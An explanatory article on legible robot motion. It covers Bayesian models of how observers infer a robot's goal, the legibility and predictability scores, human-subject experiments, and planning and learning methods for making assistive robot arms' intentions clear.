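# Legible and communicative robot behavior in human-robot assistance

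## What an observer needs to know about an assisting robot

Robot behavior is legible when a person watching can work out what the robot is trying to do. Roboticists study this mainly for machines that work close to people, such as arms that pass parts or clear tables, mobile robots in corridors, and assistive arms for people with limited use of their own arms. The need for legibility is clearest with assistive arms. Suppose a woman with a motor impairment uses a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a tissue that is next to a cup on a crowded table. The arm's software infers from her first pushes on the stick that she wants the tissue, and starts moving the arm toward it. But the cup is in the same direction, so she cannot tell which of the two the arm is helping her reach, and does not know whether to let go of the stick.

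*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this scene to describe two failures of shared autonomy, in which control combines the person's input with the robot's own assistance toward an inferred goal. If the software has inferred the right goal, the woman keeps steering anyway, because she cannot see that she could stop. If it has inferred the wrong one, she finds out only when the arm has veered well away from the tissue, and correcting it then takes real effort. Liu and colleagues had 20 people steer a dot across a screen toward one of two neighboring targets, paused each trial halfway, and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, which follows the shortest path, people answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials, close to chance. They thought the robot had understood them in only 38. The experimenters placed the targets so that the paths would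 look alike, so these figures are for a hard case, but such cases are common on crowded tables.

### What there is to communicate

In most work on legible motion, the robot has its own goal, such as a cup it is about to clear away, and the observer has to work out what that goal is. Liu and colleagues point out that an assistive arm has no goal apart from the user's, and that she needs to see its belief about her goal, meaning the probability it assigns to each goal she might have. Only she knows whether that belief is right, so showing it to her lets her correct it.

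She also needs to know how sure the robot is of its goal. An arm that moves briskly toward the tissue looks the same whether the robot is 55 or 99 percent sure of that goal, but she would want to watch it more closely at 55 percent. The robot may also have the right goal but be unable to achieve it, because the tissue is out of reach or the cup is too heavy to lift. Even when she knows the goal, she may need to know the reason for the robot's plan. For example, the arm may swing wide around a patch of table that looks empty to her because its camera has detected a glass she cannot see from her chair.

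Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) sorted such messages differently. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, they reviewed 77 papers and grouped the 172 messages they found into four types: where the robot is about to move, a call for the person's attention, the robot's current state, and an instruction, such as a request to open a door. None of these types is specifically for a robot's guess about what the person wants.

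*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned from a person and what that person thinks it has learned. A robot can narrow this gap by asking a well-chosen question. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up a chair leg, but not where to put it, can show its teacher two possible motions and ask which is better. Both motions grasp the leg but carry it to different places, so this single question shows the teacher what the robot has learned and what it is unsure of.

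### From a movement to a belief

The arm's software uses a short calculation to turn joystick inputs into a belief. Reversing the roles of person and robot in this calculation gives the usual observer model, which is the robot's model of how a person draws conclusions from its actions.

It starts from a set of candidate goals, here the tissue and the cup, and a belief over them, say one half each. The arm's path through space over time, from a start S to a goal G, is its trajectory, and each new piece of movement is evidence about G. Bayes' rule tells how to revise the belief:

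P(G | movement) ∝ P(movement | G) · P(G)

The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the chance of seeing this movement from someone who has that goal. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.)

To use the rule, the software needs that chance, and it gets it from an assumption about people: they usually choose the cheaper way to what they want, but not always. "Cheaper" refers to an efficiency cost C, which may be as simple as the length of the path. The common formula is

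P(movement | G) ∝ exp(−k · C)

where C is the cost of the movement for someone with goal G, and k, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly cost governs choice. At k = 0 every movement is equally likely and the observer learns nothing from any of them. As k grows, the formula leaves room only for the cheapest movements. An agent who chooses in this way is "noisily rational".

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. The tissue is on the left, the cup is on the right, and the stick has three positions. For someone who wants the tissue, a push to the left wastes no distance, a push straight ahead wastes half a centimeter, and a push to the right wastes two centimeters. For someone who wants the cup, left and right change places. With k = 1 per centimeter and an even starting belief, the results are these:

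| Push | Chance if she wants the tissue | Chance if she wants the cup | Belief in the tissue afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Straight ahead | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

A second push to the left would raise the belief from 0.88 to 0.98. With k = 0.5, which describes a less careful driver, the first push would have raised the belief only to 0.73.

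The middle row also describes what the woman sees when she watches the arm. While the arm moves straight ahead, toward both the tissue and the cup, an observer who reasons by this formula still considers them equally likely targets.

This approach depends on C and k, and the designer has to choose both. Liu and colleagues, for instance, add an effort term to their model of the user that penalizes hard pushes on the stick more than gentle ones. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) apply the same reasoning to a person watching a robot. They say a key challenge is finding the cost function that each observer expects the robot to minimize.

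### Why a hidden belief is hard to correct

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modeled this kind of assistance formally as what is now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goal, which only she knows at the start. The robot has a prior belief about the goal and learns more by watching her. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning what she wants, and she benefits from teaching it, even when teaching is not the quickest way to finish the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about her goal.

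That result is awkward because a person whose best move depends on the robot's belief has to know that belief to choose well. In the theory, both players know the prior and see every move, so she can compute the belief herself, given the robot's learning rule. In practice, people who control a robot with a joystick don't do this computation.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building example to show what can go wrong. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks are in place and it is the person's turn. If she wants A, the only sensible move is to put a block at the side. If she wants B, putting it at the side or on top is equally good. She wants A and puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she plays perfectly and ignores the robot, so it assigns this move a probability of 1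 if she wants A and ½ if she wants B. If the robot's probability for A was b before the move, Bayes' rule makes it 2b/(1 + b) afterward.

If the robot starts with b = 0.4, its new belief is 0.57 and it finishes shape A. If it starts with b = 0.3, its new belief is 0.46 and it finishes shape B. When the starting belief is below one third, she can't place any block that would get the robot to finish her shape, since a block on top indicates B outright. The same move therefore works with one robot and fails with another, and she can't see any difference between them. Someone who could see that b was 0.3 would at least know to speak up or stop the robot.

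Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to change how the robot interprets the person's moves. They prove that, in a certain class of these games, a robot that treats those moves as deliberate signals can identify the goal in a single step. The other remedy is to let the person see what the robot believes, and motion can do that only if people interpret motion roughly as the formula describes.

### Do people read movement this way?

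People generally see actions as aimed at goals from a very early age. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, argue that people can hardly help doing so, and that they reason in both directions between actions and goals. If they see someone pour beans into a grinder, they infer that she is making coffee, and if they know she is making coffee, they expect her to use beans. Neither inference follows from the evidence alone. A man who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Observers need a further assumption to narrow this down. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose the principle of rational action, which states that actions serve to bring about goals by the most efficient means available in the situation.

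The classic evidence comes from an animation of a ball that jumps over a barrier to reach another ball. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants take reaching the other ball to be the goal by nine months at the latest, provided that a barrier justifies the jump. In another experiment the review describes, infants of six to eight months looked longer at an inefficient reach than at a physically impossible one, in which the arm snaked around an obstacle. Longer looking is the usual sign of surprise in such studies, so the inefficient reach seems to have surprised them more.

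Csibra and Gergely cite studies in which infants extend the principle to puppets, geometric shapes and robots. This matters because the other obvious way to understand an action, imagining what one would do oneself, works poorly when the actor has a different body. They also point out that an observer who does not know the actor's constraints can apply the principle correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. This can happen with a robot arm, because most people know little about its joint limits.

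*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) made the principle quantitative by combining Bayes' rule with a noisily rational planner, much as in the joystick example, and compared the results with people's judgments. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. While the dot followed a path that was shortest for both A and B, people rated the two about equally. Once it took a step that suited only one of them, they clearly favored that goal. They also considered routes the dot had not taken. When the wall had a gap but the dot went around the wall anyway, people rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

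The best version of the model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule that picks the goal the latest step points to reached 0.96. The two made different predictions on a small set of trials in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally and only the earlier path favored A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B in those trials, as the full model predicts and the crude rule does not. A version in which the dot could never change its goal had the lowest correlation, at 0.82. So observers remember the path but also allow for a change of mind, and a robot that starts out ambiguously can still make its goal clear later.

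The experiment does not cover how an observer comes up with the possible goals. Participants were told in the instructions that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for some goal, and the goals were visible on the screen. Someone watching a real robot has to come up with them herself.

### "Legible" before 2013, and the other channels

Many roboticists concluded that if people expect efficient movement, a robot only has to move efficiently to make its goal clear. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch, in *Towards Legible Robot Navigation*, reviewed 18 articles from 2005 to 2013 and called behavior "legible" if a person can infer the robot's goals and next actions from it and it also fulfills the person's expectations. They advised that mobile robots drive as straight as possible toward the goal, behave the same way in similar situations, and add gestures such as a turn of the head.

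A straight path makes it hard to tell whether the robot arm is reaching for the tissue or the cup. Work from 2013 onward therefore distinguishes legibility from predictability, which one term had previously covered. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the right goal from the motion so far, and predictability is how well the motion matches what someone who already knows the goal expects. In the first experiment on this distinction, a sweeping arm motion revealed the goal better than a direct one. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch responded that an arm moving undisturbed is a different case from a robot whose path a person may cross, and they asked for more research.

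A robot can also communicate through lights, a screen or a voice, and researchers use "legible" loosely here too. The 2026 study *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* asks people how legible they find LED stripes, gestures and speech. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* uses the word only for communication through movement, which is the more common meaning in work on robot arms.

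Words are the clearest way for a robot to signal what it will do next. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to predict its next action. Without any signal, 14 percent of the answers were right, about what guessing among the six options would give. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44 percent, lights to 58, spoken phrases to 82 and written ones to 88. The comparison somewhat favors language, since a robot that displays "turning left" has nearly stated the correct answer. It may also underestimate motion, because the robot's path stayed the same within each scenario and nobody had optimized the postures to be readable. Still, body movement made people slightly less confident in their predictions than no signal did, even though they predicted much more accurately.

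The reasons for using the task motion itself are mostly practical. The woman at the joystick is already watching the arm. Liu and colleagues argue that a display needs extra hardware and splits the user's attention between steering the arm and reading the screen.

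## Legibility and predictability as opposite inferences

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) based legibility on inferring a goal from motion and predictability on inferring motion from a goal. Csibra and Gergely had already illustrated these two inferences with beans and a coffee grinder.

Legibility depends on an observer inferring the robot's goal from the part of its trajectory she has seen, from the start S to the current position Q. The less of the trajectory she needs to be both confident and correct, the more legible the motion. For predictability, she is given the goal and imagines the whole trajectory before the robot moves. The motion is more predictable the closer it comes to the trajectory she imagined.

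Dragan and Srinivasa compare legibility and predictability to two kinds of handwriting. Friends who open someone's diary expect the usual hurried scrawl, so careful handwriting would surprise them even though it is easier to read.

Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), adds two properties that involve no observer. Functional motion only has to reach the goal without a collision, and a planner that samples paths at random may produce a different path on every run. Consistent motion changes only slightly when the objects move slightly. An arm's motion can have both properties and still follow a path that nobody expected and that doesn't reveal the goal until the end.

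### From a piece of motion to a belief

The joystick example needed only the cost of a single push. An arm's motion is a long curve, and the observer has seen only the beginning of it, so the robot has to work out how likely an unfinished trajectory is for each goal. The derivation again starts from Bayes' rule:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) · P(G)

Dragan and Srinivasa calculate P(S→Q | G) by considering every trajectory from S to G and finding what share of the total probability belongs to those that begin with the segment the observer has seen.

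This requires a probability for each complete trajectory, and the model uses exp(−k·C), as in the joystick example. Dragan derives this formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the observer expects only that the robot's trajectories have a certain average cost. Of the many probability distributions with that average, the one with maximum entropy adds the fewest assumptions, and it is exp(−k·C) divided by its total. The rationality coefficient k is chosen to give the expected average cost, so an observer who expects a more efficient robot has a higher k.

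Costs add up along a path, and the exponential turns a sum of costs into a product of probabilities. The piece already seen therefore becomes a separate factor:

P(S→Q | G) = exp(−k·C(S→Q)) · ∫exp(−k·C(Q→G)) / ∫exp(−k·C(S→G))

The upper integral adds up all the ways of getting from Q to G, and the lower one all the ways of getting from S to G. For an arm with many joints, both take too long to compute exactly. Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, which relies on the fact that the cheapest trajectory contributes most and that contributions fall off around it roughly as a bell curve. Each integral is then about exp(−k × the lowest cost) times a factor for the width of the bell. The lowest cost of getting from Q to G is the remaining cost V_G(Q). If C is a quadratic function, such as the sum of squared speeds along the path, the width factors are constant and drop out. What remains is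 the observer's belief:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−k·[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

The bracket is the extra cost of reaching G by continuing from the robot's motion so far, compared with taking the best trajectory from the start. It is calculated as if the rest of the motion will be perfectly efficient. If the motion would still be wasteful for some goal, that goal loses probability. The "wasted" distances in the joystick example were extra costs of this kind. Subtracting V_G(S) keeps an object from being judged the most likely goal merely because it was close to the hand at the start.

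The cost so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The modeled observer's belief therefore depends on where the arm started and where it is now, but not on the route between them. If the arm made a full loop on its way to Q, this observer would hold the same belief as if the arm had gone there directly. A real person would wonder about the loop and might doubt that the robot was reaching for any of the objects. Dragan's more general version allows a different cost function for each goal, in which case the route does affect the belief.

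### The two scores

The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole motion, of the probability that the observer gives the true goal G*:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and f(t) is a weight that decreases over time. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. Every trajectory to G* starts from the same prior belief and ends at the same object, so their scores differ only because of the motion in between, and the weight makes the early part count most.

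The predictability score is simpler:

Predictability = exp(−C)

with k folded into C. The cheapest trajectory is the most predictable one. The number itself depends on the units of C, so it is useful only for comparing trajectories for the same task.

Both scores use the same C but reward different motion. Predictability compares a trajectory with other trajectories to the same goal, so any extra cost lowers its score. For legibility, the robot still chooses among trajectories, but the probabilities sum to one across goals. A costly trajectory can therefore score well if it would be even costlier for every other goal.

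### Two cups

An invented example illustrates the difference. A hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the right-hand cup at (1, 4), while another cup sits at (−1, 4). The cost is path length, k is 5, and the observer initially gives each cup a probability of one half of being the target. Each cup is √17, or about 4.12, from the start.

A straight reach for the right cup passes through (0.25, 1). At that point the hand has traveled 1.03 and is 3.09 from the right cup and 3.25 from the left one. The total path length is 4.12 for the right cup, which is the shortest possible, and 4.28 for the left cup, which is 0.16 longer than necessary. The exponentials are 1 for the right cup and 0.45 for the left, so the observer assigns the right cup a probability of 1/(1 + 0.45) = 0.69.

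Suppose the hand instead goes first to (1, 1), directly in front of the right cup, and then straight on. At (1, 1) it has traveled 1.41 and is 3.00 from the right cup and 3.61 from the left one. Its route is therefore 0.29 longer than the direct path if the target is the right cup and 0.90 longer if it is the left. The exponentials are 0.233 and 0.011, so the probability that the target is the right cup is 0.95.

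| | Straight reach | Path through (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the right cup, one unit forward | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Total length | 4.12 | 4.41 |
| Legibility score, at constant speed with f = T − t | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Predictability, relative to the straight reach | 1 | 0.23 |

The second path is 7 percent longer. Someone who already knew the robot was reaching for the right cup would consider this path about a quarter as likely as the straight one. Someone who did not know the goal would be nearly sure of it by the time the robot had moved a quarter of the way forward.

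These values depend heavily on k. With k = 1, the two beliefs at that point would be 0.54 and 0.65, so the bent path would still be clearer but would leave the observer unsure of the goal. Because path length is not a quadratic cost, the width factors do not cancel exactly, and the formula is a rougher approximation than it is for squared speeds.

Two papers about when people correct a robot, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), still compute legibility with path length as C and T − t as the weight. The formula in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* has no k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1 in whatever unit is used for length. The choice of unit can therefore matter a good deal. If the two cups are 20 centimeters apart and lengths are in meters, the observer at (1,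 1) would give the right cup a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.95. The bent path still ranks above the straight one, but such a number isn't a reliable measure of a person's actual confidence.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) keep the definitions but change the belief formula. They consider the observer's belief impractical to obtain directly, so they assume that the chance of seeing the hand at a given point falls off as a bell curve around each goal. This is quick to compute, but it omits velocity and path cost. With the two cups above, the belief depends only on how far the hand is to one side. A hand slightly right of center would be equally informative at the start of the reach and just before the cups, whereas under the path-length formula the later position is much stronger evidence.

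### When the two coincide

The bent path helps only because, early in a straight reach, the hand could plausibly be heading for the left cup. If the left cup were behind the hand, at (−1, −4), the right cup's probability would already exceed 0.999 by the time a straight reach passed (0.25, 1). A detour could add almost nothing, so the efficient path would be both the most predictable and practically the most legible. Conversely, Dragan and Srinivasa show that as two goals move closer together, the legible trajectory has to bend further from the expected one.

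Legibility and predictability also coincide when the target is the middle one of three. If a cup at (0, 4) is added to the original pair and becomes the target, moving the hand straight forward to (0, 1) raises that cup's probability only from one third to 0.38. Exaggerating the motion doesn't help, because a swing to either side suggests one of the outer cups. At (0.25, 1), the middle cup's probability is down to 0.36 and the right cup's is up to 0.44. The straight path is therefore the most legible one available, but still not very legible. On a crowded table, an observer may be unable to tell from motion alone which object the robot is reaching for until the arm is nearly there.

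### The experiment with three characters

Dragan and Srinivasa report an experiment that tested whether legibility and predictability also differ for human observers, not only for the modeled observer described so far. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded those who failed an attention check, such as naming the robot's color. Participants watched videos in which a character reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), a two-armed mobile robot named HERB, or a human actor.

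For each character, the researchers designed one direct reach and one that swung out to the right, toward the target's side. They made sure that the direct reach had the higher predictability score and the swinging reach the higher legibility score. HERB's direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its swinging reach scored 0.42 and 0.67, so the model predicted only a modest gain in legibility. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both videos. The actor's head was outside the frame so that viewers could not see where the actor was looking.

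To measure predictability, the researchers told participants the goal and asked them to imagine and draw the path they expected. Participants then watched both reaches and rated how well each matched that path on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure legibility, a separate group watched a single reach and stopped the video as soon as they knew which object the character wanted. Correct answers scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero.

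The swinging reach averaged 6.75 on this legibility measure and the direct reach 5.73. Someone who stopped the video at a random moment and guessed would average 2.5. The difference between the two reaches was statistically significant (p = .019) but small, with trajectory accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in people's scores (η² = .02). Giving zero for every wrong answer unrealistically assumes that a mistaken viewer would stay mistaken to the end, so the researchers also estimated the chance of a correct answer at each moment. That chance was higher for the swinging reach throughout.

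The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but less clear for the human, although the difference between characters was not statistically significant. People who watched the actor swing an arm outward usually named the right object, but they took longer to decide. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that viewers have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them less confident.

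People rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher on predictability on average (p < .001). The article again gives an effect size of .02, but the test statistic printed next to it implies about .06, which is still modest. The difference in ratings also varied widely between the characters. For the dot, the direct reach clearly matched expectations better. For the human, both the article and Dragan's thesis count the difference as support for the hypothesis, yet print its p-value as 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, since 0.028 would be significant. The article appears to contain a similar error elsewhere, where it calls another result significant but prints p = 0.45, although the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. As printed, though, the predictability result is secure only for the dot.

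### HERB and the problem of the right cost

The prediction failed for HERB. People rated the swinging reach as at least as close to what they had expected as the direct one, and their drawings were consistent with these ratings. They mostly drew straight lines for the dot and the human, but their drawings for HERB were split between straight lines and paths that swung out much like the "legible" reach.

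To find out why, the researchers asked five people without a technical background to describe how HERB would reach for the object, and each described a different motion. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came in from the right. Another also expected HERB to reach from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB could move only one joint at a time and would trace two straight segments with a corner between them. The other two imagined that it would grasp the bottle from above, or push against the second object for support.

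Each of these people expected HERB to act efficiently, but they had different beliefs about its body or its priorities. The model's C penalized fast and roundabout movement of the hand, but had no term for a bulky gripper or stiff joints. The choice of C was therefore at fault, and the result is still consistent with the idea that people expect efficient motion. It also means that no single C can describe every observer of an unfamiliar robot, and Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the person watching it.

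The HERB result also weakens the evidence that legibility and predictability conflict. Viewers identified HERB's goal sooner from the swinging reach, but many of them had expected a swing, so for them the legible motion was also the predictable one. The dot provides clearer evidence of a conflict, because people identified its goal sooner from the reach they expected less.

Two of the five expected a swing because they saw the second object as something to avoid, and on a real table it is hard to tell avoidance from a deliberate signal. The two are distinct in the model. When Dragan and Srinivasa placed an obstacle that was not a possible goal on the target's side, the legible path moved closer to the obstacle than an efficient path would, to get away from the other possible goal. An observer who expects a careful robot may find that path strange.

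Letting people watch the robot first can narrow the gap between C and what they expect. Dragan's thesis describes another online study in which participants saw HERB reach directly for an object in a different place, then chose which of the two original reaches better matched their expectations. Seventy percent chose the direct one. The thesis reports 16 participants and p = .0251, but these numbers are inconsistent, because at least 11 of 16 people would choose the direct reach by chance about one time in ten. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) studied the idea more fully in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* and found that watching a robot made people significantly better at predicting its motion. The size of the improvement depended on how natural the motion was, so familiarization cannot make up for a badly chosen C.

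The alternative is to learn C, or the expectation itself, from people. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) keep both 2013 definitions but call the assumption that robot and observer share a cost "convenient but restrictive". They propose collecting motions that people demonstrate or endorse for a known goal and fitting a probability distribution to them. Predictability is the average log-probability per step of the robot's motion under that distribution. Since full demonstrations can be impractical, they also use interventions, multiplying each motion's probability by the estimated chance that a person would let it run without intervening. For a woman who cannot easily move her arm through a whole reach, stopping or nudging the robot may be the only practical way to show it what she expects.

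## Computing legible trajectories and policies

The legibility score ranks existing trajectories, but a robot also needs a way to find good ones. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, used functional gradient ascent. The planner starts with a trajectory, calculates how a small change at each point would affect the score, shifts the whole trajectory slightly in the direction that most increases the score, and repeats.

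### Bending a path step by step

The starting trajectory is the efficient one, with the lowest cost C. The planner stores it as a list of waypoints, evenly spaced in time, and holds the first and last fixed. At each waypoint it needs the direction in which a small shift would most increase the observer's belief in the true goal G*. It can work this out one waypoint at a time, because the modeled observer ignores the route the hand took to get there. The gradient that Dragan and Srinivasa derive comes down to

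∇Legibility(t) ∝ f(t) · k · P(G*) · Σ P(G) · [∇V_G(q) − ∇V_G*(q)]

Here q is the waypoint at time t, the sum runs over all the goals, and each P is the observer's belief at q. The term ∇V_G(q) points in the direction in which the remaining cost of reaching G rises fastest. Each other goal therefore pushes the waypoint toward positions where the remaining cost is higher for that goal and lower for the true goal. The push is stronger the more the observer still believes in the other goal.

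If each waypoint simply followed its own push, the path would develop kinks. The update prevents this:

ξ_new = ξ_old + (1/η) · M⁻¹ · ∇Legibility

The number η sets the size of the step, and the matrix M determines which changes count as large. Dragan and Srinivasa use the second derivatives of C for M, so a change that makes the motion jerky counts as large. Multiplying by M⁻¹ spreads a change at one waypoint over the whole path, in amounts that decrease linearly toward the two fixed ends.

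The two cups from the earlier example show one such step. The hand starts at (0, 0), the target is at (1, 4) and the other cup is at (−1, 4). This time C is half the sum of squared speeds, the hand advances one unit per second, k is 5, and f(t) = T − t. The straight path has three waypoints between its ends:

| Waypoint | Belief in the right cup | Push to the right | Shift after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
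| (0.25, 1) | 0.70 | 2.11 | 0.100 |
| (0.50, 2) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.091 |
| (0.75, 3) | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.046 |

The step size here moves the first waypoint by 0.1. The last waypoint gets almost no push of its own, because the observer is already sure by then, but it still moves nearly half as far as the first. This single step raises the belief at the first waypoint from 0.70 to 0.76.

All the pushes point to the right, away from the other cup, so after many steps the path swings out like the exaggerated reach in the experiment with three characters. Exaggeration is a standard animation technique, but here it follows from the difference between the two gradients, without an explicit rule in the planner. With two goals and this C, that difference points from the other goal toward the target everywhere, and the push never quite reaches zero. Without a limit, the planner would keep bending the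 path forever, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost with the predictability bound B.

The arrangement of the goals determines how much the hand's path must bend. If the cups were half as far apart, the belief at the first waypoint of a straight reach would be only 0.55. To raise it to 0.70, the hand would have to be directly in front of the target after one second, when a straight reach would have covered only a quarter of that sideways distance. Shrinking the whole scene has a similar effect, because switching to the other object then takes the robot little extra movement.

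The weight f(t) determines where the path bends. With f(t) = T − t, the push at the second waypoint is a third of the push at the first. If the weight were constant, it would be half, and the path would bulge later.

### Obstacles and local optima

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum of the legibility score, which may not be the highest one. A path that passes an obstacle on the left cannot gradually turn into one that passes it on the right, so the result depends on the starting path. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the score can have several local maxima even without obstacles, and that the efficient path may be a poor starting point.

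The remaining cost V_G is harder to compute. When C penalizes only squared speeds, V_G has a simple formula, and the optimization runs in real time even for an arm with many joints. When C also penalizes closeness to obstacles, there is usually no such formula, and computing V_G(q) means solving a planning problem. A path with 100 waypoints on a table with five objects would require solving 500 of these problems for every update.

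Dragan and Srinivasa suggest approximating V_G and judging the approximation by its effect on legibility. A crude approximation may be good enough, because the gradient contains only differences between goals. If lifting the arm over the table's edge adds the same amount to V_G whatever the robot is reaching for, the planner can leave that amount out.

### Learning from how people respond

Gradient ascent also needs the right C, which can differ between observers. Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, avoided modeling the observer by using reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries variations of its behavior and moves toward those that earn more reward.

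In the experiment, which had thirty participants, a humanoid robot reached for a button and pressed it while a person predicted which button it would be and pressed one of the same color as soon as they felt confident. The robot earned more reward the faster the two completed the task correctly. The reward contained no term for legibility, but legible motion earned more because people could act sooner when the motion revealed the button early. Motion that the robot had optimized with one person was also more legible to others, although how widely this held depended on how the software represented the motion. An earlier study, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*, had produced legible behavior the same way, through random variation and a reward for fast, successful teamwork.

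This approach bases the robot's reward on what people actually do, which no formula for the observer's belief is guaranteed to predict. However, a person has to be present for the training, and the robot may learn a way of moving that suits only the layout it trained on. In *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, Bied and Chetouani (2020) studied how to incorporate an observer's reactions into the learning process more generally.

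A robot can instead learn a model of the observer and use a planner to generate its motion. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, argue that learned policies are hard to transfer to unfamiliar environments. They describe a system by Zhao and colleagues that trains a neural network to predict, from part of an arm's trajectory, which goal an observer would expect. The network then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, so no person has to watch each attempt. But that system learns from good demonstrations of legible motion, which are scarce. *SLOT-V* fits its observer model to robot trajectories labeled by people, and these can include bad examples.

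Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the legibility score from examples of behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain such examples. The researchers use it because experts who assign legibility values by hand are subjective and inconsistent, and cannot keep up when the task is complicated. They first recover a legibility function alone, then one together with an ordinary task reward. Recovering both is harder because the same detour could be meant to make the behavior clear or could be worthwhile for the task itself.

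### Diffusion models

Most recent work on learned legible motion uses diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove noise from examples. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Diffusion Policy, a robot controller of this kind, generates an arm's next few actions from its recent states. The version used here also takes a goal as input.

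Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024), in *Legibility Diffuser*, trained such a model on demonstrations by people who steered a robot arm remotely. The arm picked up one of two neighboring blocks, sometimes by a direct route and sometimes with a wide swing. Nobody labeled the demonstrations as legible or illegible. When the robot moves, the model receives a target goal g* and an opposing goal g−, and predicts the noise in a draft of the next actions three times: once for each goal and once with no goal (∅). It then combines the predictions:

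ε = (1 + w) · ε(g*) − α · w · ε(g−) − (1 − α) · w · ε(∅)

The guidance weight w sets how strongly the model favors distinctive actions, and α divides the correction between the opposing goal and no goal. (The article's formula has g* in the second term, but its text describes g−.) With α = 1, the formula becomes ε(g*) + w · [ε(g*) − ε(g−)]. Like the difference between gradients in the older method, the bracketed term moves the actions toward those that fit the target and away from those that fit the other block. The method uses no cost function. The demonstrations define what a reach for each block looks like, so the implied observer expects the robot to move as the demonstrators did. This observer also judges the goal from only the latest stretch of motion.

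For the simulated blocks, the best settings were α = 1 and w = 7.5, with w halved after each batch of actions. Keeping w high drove the arm into positions unlike any in the demonstrations, from which the arm often could not recover. Longer tasks needed a slower decay.

Bronars and colleagues scored legibility by the arm's distance from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments, and scaled the result so that the most legible demonstration scored 1. Their method averaged 1.14 in simulation and 0.68 on a real arm, compared with 0.77 and 0.42 for the unguided model. Both models picked up the block every time in simulation and 97 percent of the time on the real arm. But every time step adds a positive amount to the score, so a slower reach can score higher without being any clearer, which makes results above 1 hard to interpret.

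A kitchen task tested longer sequences. The target goal and the opposing goal each required moving five objects and differed in only one, so a legible robot would move that object early. The gain was clear when the object came first in the demonstrators' usual order (0.86 against 0.67) and small when it came late (0.26 against 0.22). An ideal robot would have scored 0.73 in the late case, but the demonstrators had always moved the objects in the same order, so the model had no example of moving the distinguishing object first.

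*Legibility Diffuser* is designed to produce the most legible motion in its data. Shi and colleagues wanted to control how legible the motion is. They generated many curved paths to each goal, scored them with their bell-curve model of the observer's belief, and converted the score rankings into labels from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model generates a coarse path from the start, the goal, a map of the observer's belief across the workspace, and the desired label. A second model converts the path into robot actions.

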